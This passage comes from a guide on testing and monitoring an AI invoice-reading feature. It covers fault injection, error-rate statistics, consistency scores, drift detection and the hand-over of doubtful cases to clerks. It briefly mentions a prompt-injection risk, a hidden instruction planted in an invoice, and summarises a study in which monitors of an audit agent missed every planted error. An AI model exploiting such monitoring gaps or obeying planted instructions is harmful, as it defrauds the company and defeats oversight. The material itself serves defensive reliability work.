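Keeping clerks in practice costs more. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If each clerk reads ten ordinary invoices a day from scratch, this costs about $800 per clerk each month. If those invoices come from the high-confidence group, the work also serves as a random recheck of payments that nobody else would examine, which offsets some of the cost.

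### What a hand-over entry must state

A complete entry for the invoice reader's doubtful amounts might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who receives the case | Two named accounts clerks; the accountant for German number formats |
| What they see | The whole invoice, the purchase order and the reason for the doubt; the reader's amount appears only after the clerk has typed one |
| How long they have | Two working days |
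| What happens if nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, and the accounts manager gets the case on the third day |
| How many cases they can take | 160 a day for two clerks; 240 with a third, who needs an hour to start |
| How often they miss an error | 30%, from a test with 100 planted errors |

The people who receive the case need the skill and the authority to settle it. Experience can greatly affect how they respond to the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it, while the very experienced readers' share didn't change.

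If nobody answers, the system should take the action that stays safe the longest. For an invoice, that means holding the payment. If the system paid automatically after a deadline, invoices would be paid unchecked whenever reviewers were too busy to respond.

The capacity line should cover a bad day as well as a normal one. The clerks usually get 100 doubtful invoices a day and can check 160. But if a popular accounting program changes its invoice layout, the reader might mark half the day's 500 invoices as doubtful. Even three clerks couldn't check all 250, and they would fall behind as Waymo's remote staff did in the blackout. They could keep up by spending three minutes on each invoice instead of six, but the 30% miss rate came from six-minute checks and would no longer apply. The entry should therefore specify that clerks keep to six minutes, take the invoices due soonest and let the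 others wait.

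## Testing the written behaviour and keeping it true

The clerks' 30% miss rate came from a test with 100 planted errors. Most other figures in the invoice reader's file are still estimates. For example, nobody has switched the reader off on a working day to see whether three clerks start within an hour. A team should test each line of a failure record before release by causing the failure on purpose, and repeat the test when the system changes, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

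### A test for each line

Engineers call this *fault injection*. For the invoice reader, the tests might be:

| Line of the record | Test | The line holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Give the reader 50 invoices of the kind the record describes and 50 ordinary ones | The failure appears mainly in the first 50 |
| Effect | Let a wrong amount run through a test copy of the payments system | The loss is no larger than the record states |
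| Detection | Run the same invoices twice, once with wrong amounts planted and once without | The checks stop the wrong amounts and pass the right ones |
| Response | Disconnect the reader at 10 am on a busy day | The purchase-order rule starts within 5 minutes and three clerks within an hour |
| Recovery time | Return to the previous version, then search for every payment the faulty one got wrong | Both jobs finish within the stated times |
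| Owner | Phone the owner without warning | The owner or a deputy switches off automatic payments within 5 minutes |

The injected faults should include slow replies and missing, damaged or unfamiliar inputs, as well as outages. The payments system might take 90 seconds to reply, a scan might stop halfway down the page, a purchase order might be missing, or a handwritten invoice might arrive in Thai. The team should write down the expected behaviour before each test, so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

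Response time should be measured from the start of the fault. Suppose an alarm takes 40 minutes to sound and the purchase-order rule takes effect five minutes later. About 42 invoices pass through the faulty reader before the alarm, and a record that covers only the last five minutes omits them.

A rollback rehearsal should restore everything the old version depended on, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt or with a cut-off set for the new model. After restoring the old model, prompt and cut-off, the team can run 100 invoices with known answers and compare the results with the old version's original results.

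Some companies inject faults into live systems, a practice called *chaos engineering*. It grew out of tools at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). One of these tools, Chaos Monkey, shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites research attributing up to 92% of critical failures to bad error-handling code. Such code seldom runs in normal operation, so its faults can stay hidden until the code is needed.

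Live tests suit some lines of the record better than others. Disconnecting the reader for a morning is fairly safe, and only a live test can show how quickly busy clerks drop their other work. Tests that plant wrong amounts belong in a separate copy of the system if real money could otherwise leave the company. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes fault-injection software intended only for such copies. The software labels each false reply so that anyone reading the logs can tell it from a real failure.

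AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends running such experiments at least monthly. It also recommends setting acceptance criteria for each scenario, including when the fallback should start, how much loss of quality is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Monthly tests are practical when software runs them, but a small accounts department might hold quarterly rehearsals of the parts that need people.

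### What injected faults do to agents

Pan and colleagues point to experiments by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), whose software, AgentChaos, alters a language model's replies before they reach an AI agent. Most of its 65 settings use one of six faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters, or a reply in the wrong format. A fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls.

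The researchers measured how many percentage points each agent system lost in the share of problems it solved at the first attempt, averaged over the fault settings. These are the losses on one set of programming problems, with four different models:

| Agent system | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Agents work in sequence: plan, write, debug | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
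| MAD | Agents debate an answer | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | One agent writes code, another runs it, and they repeat | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Several agents revise the work together | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The AgentChaos website says that the ranking of the systems is identical for all four models. The table supports this only for MapCoder, which always lost the most, while the order of the other three varies. MapCoder is vulnerable because each stage builds on the one before, so a damaged plan spoils everything after it. A single early fault cut the success of such sequential systems by up to 84 points.

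Shortened replies did the most damage, even though other faults were more dramatic. Agents usually noticed a server error and tried again, but they often accepted a shortened or empty reply as complete. The diagnostic methods that the researchers tried identified shortened replies only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers a benchmark for diagnosing faults. It injects them into tools, models, safety filters and messages between agents, then tests whether the logs can be used to locate them.

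Agents also have more trouble with bad data than with broken tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault, with ten tests of each. They passed 92% of the tests in which a tool malfunctioned and 92% of the security tests, but only about 48% of the tests in which a tool returned poor-quality data.

Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that most agents coped with injected faults almost perfectly. The design of their test may account for much of the difference. They injected a fault into 20% of calls, but their published code retries each faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults survive all three retries, so an agent would receive one on about 2% of its calls. Nine in ten of the faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and server errors. A team that copies this test should add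 plausible wrong replies, such as an invoice with its last page missing.

These experiments help find which faults a system handles badly, but they don't predict how often an agent will fail in use. The researchers chose the faults and how often they occurred, and a real service seldom damages every reply.

### How many error-free cases a claim needs

Fault injection tests what happens after a failure. Showing that a failure is rare requires counting. Suppose the team wants to show that the reader gets no more than 0.25% of its high-confidence amounts wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent invoices contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team finds the rate at which an error-free result would be only 5% likely:

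(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if the team checks n invoices and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate of 0.25% or less, the team needs about 1,200 error-free invoices, which cost $4,800 to check.

A reader with an error rate of exactly 0.25% has only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires getting through 1,200 invoices without an error. For a 50% chance of passing, it needs an error rate of about 0.06%. For a 90% chance, it needs a rate of about 0.009%, or one error in 11,400 invoices.

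A good reader is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few errors. The team can make the same claim if it finds no more than two errors in 2,520 invoices. A reader with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass this test 54% of the time, compared with 30% for the shorter one. The team must choose the length in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if it keeps adding invoices until the result looks good.

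The formula also works only if the person checking catches every error. If clerks miss 30% of errors, the team needs about 1,700 checks that find no errors, instead of 1,200. The invoices must be independent too. If all 1,200 come from one supplier, they test little more than one layout.

Testing to confirm that a failure is very rare would take impractically long. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such an error to show that it met this target. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument.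 If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about one in two.

The invoice reader's most expensive failure is too rare to test directly. The team guessed that a hidden instruction would succeed once every two years, or once in 240,000 invoices. Confirming that would take 720,000 invoices without a success, which is six years' worth, and criminals would change their methods in the meantime. The team can instead test the rule that limits the damage, by submitting invoices well above a supplier's previous highest bill and checking that every payment is held for a person to review.

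### Why one pass is not enough

A language model can read an invoice correctly in one run and misread the same invoice in the next. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could, and the results still varied from run to run. If a model misreads a particular invoice in 10% of runs, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five tests will miss it 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

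Researchers therefore distinguish two measures. *Pass@k* counts a task as passed if any of k attempts succeeds, while *pass^k* requires all k to succeed. Suppose two invoice readers are each right on 90% of runs. The first is always right on 90 of 100 invoices and always wrong on the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of being right each time it reads any invoice.

| | First reader | Second reader |
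|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Right on all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |

For a feature that pays bills, pass^k is the relevant measure, because the company pays each invoice only once and needs that payment to be right whichever run it gets. One advantage of the second reader's mistakes is that repeated runs would disagree and so reveal some doubt. The first reader's runs would agree even when wrong, but the team could find its ten bad invoices in testing and write a rule for them.

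Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. From each agent's five attempts at a task, they calculated

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the others, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Accuracy has improved much faster than consistency. On the airline customer-service tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.795. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy for the newer model, but a consistency score of only 0.829. With five runs of 26 tasks, these scores mean that roughly six to eight tasks had mixed results for GPT-5.2 and five to seven for GPT-5.5.

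Consistency scores should be reported alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency. The least accurate agent, which is right 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. An early version of the research mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The tracker corrects this error, so comparisons between agents should use the newer figures.

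A record might therefore require the reader to be right on all five attempts at each of 60 invoices. Repeated attempts at the same invoice are not independent, so the team should count 60 trials rather than 300 when applying the rule of three. For the feature that answers questions about invoices, the five attempts should also vary the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents that recovered well from technical faults still failed when someone rephrased the same request.

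### Watching for drift

Tests done before release become less reliable as the inputs, the model or the tools change. Engineers call this change *drift*. In the earlier example, a new supplier's layout raised the number of wrong amounts in the high-confidence group from 20 to 120 a month without warning.

Rechecking a random sample would probably catch this. Suppose clerks recheck 400 high-confidence payments every month, at a cost of $1,600. Allowing for the 30% of errors they miss, they would find an average of 0.7 errors in a normal month and 4.2 after the change. If the team investigates whenever the clerks find three or more in a month, it will catch the change in the first month 79% of the time and have a false alarm in about 3% of normal months.

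Signals that take less work to collect can give an earlier warning. Software can count incoming invoices by supplier and layout, and report a new layout on the day it arrives. Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking when the feature abstains and when a person overrides its answer.

The invoice reader normally holds back about 100 invoices a day, and clerks change about 6% of the amounts they check. A jump to 150 held invoices suggests that the inputs have changed. If clerks start changing fewer amounts, either the invoice reader has improved or the clerks have stopped looking carefully. Planting a few errors would show whether the clerks still catch them. Each log entry should also record the versions of the model, prompt and tools, or nobody will be able to tell which change came first.

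Monitoring can fail too. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on an AI system that examines a company's invoices, purchase orders and bank statements for an audit. They created document sets for 120 fictional companies and ran the system once on each clean set. For 100 of the companies, they also ran it once on a copy with a planted error, such as a wrong total, for 220 runs in all.

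The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same whether or not the documents contained an error. Two known defects in the system masked everything else. One component read every document as an invoice. Another was supposed to compare documents but received nothing to compare and reported "pass" every time.

One monitor raised a serious alert on every run because the test software had counted hidden Mac files as documents. This false alarm made up 220 of the 243 findings that the sorting rules sent to people. Boston and colleagues count that low total as a success, but the rules could not have sent people the planted errors because no monitor had picked them out.

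Four of the five researchers work at Reins AI, which has a commercial interest in methods for making agents reliable, and the paper concludes that organisations should start monitoring early. The researchers also chose a system they knew was defective, so the study can't show how common such masking is. It does show why a detection test needs both clean and faulty inputs. If the invoice team had seen only passes, it might have concluded that its purchase-order check was working when the check had no purchase orders to read.

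### Closing the loop on failures

Reliability engineers handle failures in use with a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS). Someone reports each failure, an analyst looks for the cause, the owner makes a change, and the team confirms that the failure has become rarer before closing the case. Railway's support thread about the first lost database volume was a report without the later steps.

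Pan and colleagues treat retraining an AI feature, giving it a new policy or tightening its permissions as a repair whose effect the team should measure. They show why this requires a rate using 479 *disengagements*, cases in which self-driving test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
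|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | Down 2%, possibly by chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | Up 1%, possibly by chance |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate for the distance driven. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's. An invoice team can make the same mistake if it tracks the number of overrides instead of the rate. If overrides rise from 126 to 150 while checks rise from 2,000 to 3,000, the clerks have more corrections to make, but the override rate has fallen from 6.3% to 5%.

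The last column needed a second correction because the usual formula for counts assumes that events occur independently, and Waymo's monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if events were independent. Under that formula, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, the fall could easily have been due to chance, so they advise continued monitoring rather than a claim of progress. Invoice errors cluster too, because one supplier's new layout can produce 50 in a day.

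Disengagement counts are also an imperfect measure of danger. A disengagement isn't a crash, and the counts leave out hazardous moments when nobody took over. Override counts similarly leave out errors that clerks don't notice.

Suppose the invoice reader misreads 12 of 300 German invoices in October. The team retrains it, and in November it misreads 4 of 200. The error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, but a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the retraining had done nothing. The owner should keep the case open or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

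### What should reopen the record

Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, apart from any legal duty to update the documents. A full retest after every small edit would be too expensive, so the team should decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to do |
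|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, confidence groups and the cut-off | Run all the marked invoices again and rebuild the table of confidence groups |
| New prompt | How the reader interprets "amount" and when it holds back | Run the 60 test invoices five times each |
| New tool or payments software | Timeouts, number formats and the undo procedure | Repeat the fault injection and the rollback rehearsal |
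| New suppliers or users | The mix of inputs, and the effect of a mistake | Measure each new kind of invoice separately and review the effect line |
| An incident or near miss | The list of failures, or one of its scores | Correct the record and look for the same cause in other records |

The hardest changes for a team to control are those its supplier makes. Many features depend on a model that runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier may replace the model or change its settings or safety filters. Rabanser and colleagues warn that frequent updates can affect reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

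The team can detect many of these changes with a fixed set of *sentinel cases*, such as 200 invoices with known answers that the reader processes every night. The team should count changed answers as well as wrong ones. If the reader normally changes two of its 200 answers but one night changes 12, six from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, its accuracy is the same but the model has probably changed. The team should add new invoices from time to time, because the set can only reveal changes that affect the kinds of invoice it contains.

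The team should also ask for a contract that includes a fixed model version, notice before the supplier withdraws it, and enough time to test the replacement. Even a team that has rehearsed a rollback can't do one without access to the old version, so the fallback for a bad update should be something the company controls, such as the purchase-order rule.

### The finished record

The team decides not to rely on retraining for German invoices. It adds a small program, separate from the model, that recognises the German number format and sends those invoices to the accountant. The finished record, with invented names and test results, might read:

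| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The reader takes a German amount such as 1.250,00 as 1.25 and may report high confidence |
| Trigger | A supplier writes a comma before the cents; about 300 invoices a month |
| Effect | The company pays far too little and may owe late fees; $400 on average |
| Frequency without the safeguard | 4% of German invoices, or 12 a month, costing $4,800 |
| Detection | The format program checks every invoice before payment; staff also compare accounts with suppliers' statements each month |
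| Longest time undetected | One month, if the format program misses an invoice |
| Response | The payment waits, and the accountant enters the amount from the original |
| Time to invoke | Under one second to hold the payment; two working days for the accountant's decision |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, and the accounts manager gets the case on the third day |
| Capacity | 15 German invoices on a normal day; the accountant can check 30 |
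| Recovery time for the feature | 5 minutes to stop automatic payment of all invoices from German suppliers |
| Recovery time for earlier mistakes | Three working days to find and correct every affected payment |
| Evidence | The program recognised all 300 German invoices in a test, so it probably misses no more than 1%; staff found all 20 planted payments in three days |
| What still gets through | About 1.5 wrong payments a month, mostly the accountant's own mistakes, costing $600 |
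| Owner | Maria Keller, accounts manager, who can switch off automatic payments; deputy, Sam Ortiz |
| Versions tested | Reader 4.2, prompt 17, format program 1.3; 30 November 2026 |
| Reopen if | The model, prompt, scanner or payments software changes; suppliers start using another format, such as the Swiss 1'250.00; another department starts using the amounts; or the company pays any German invoice wrongly |
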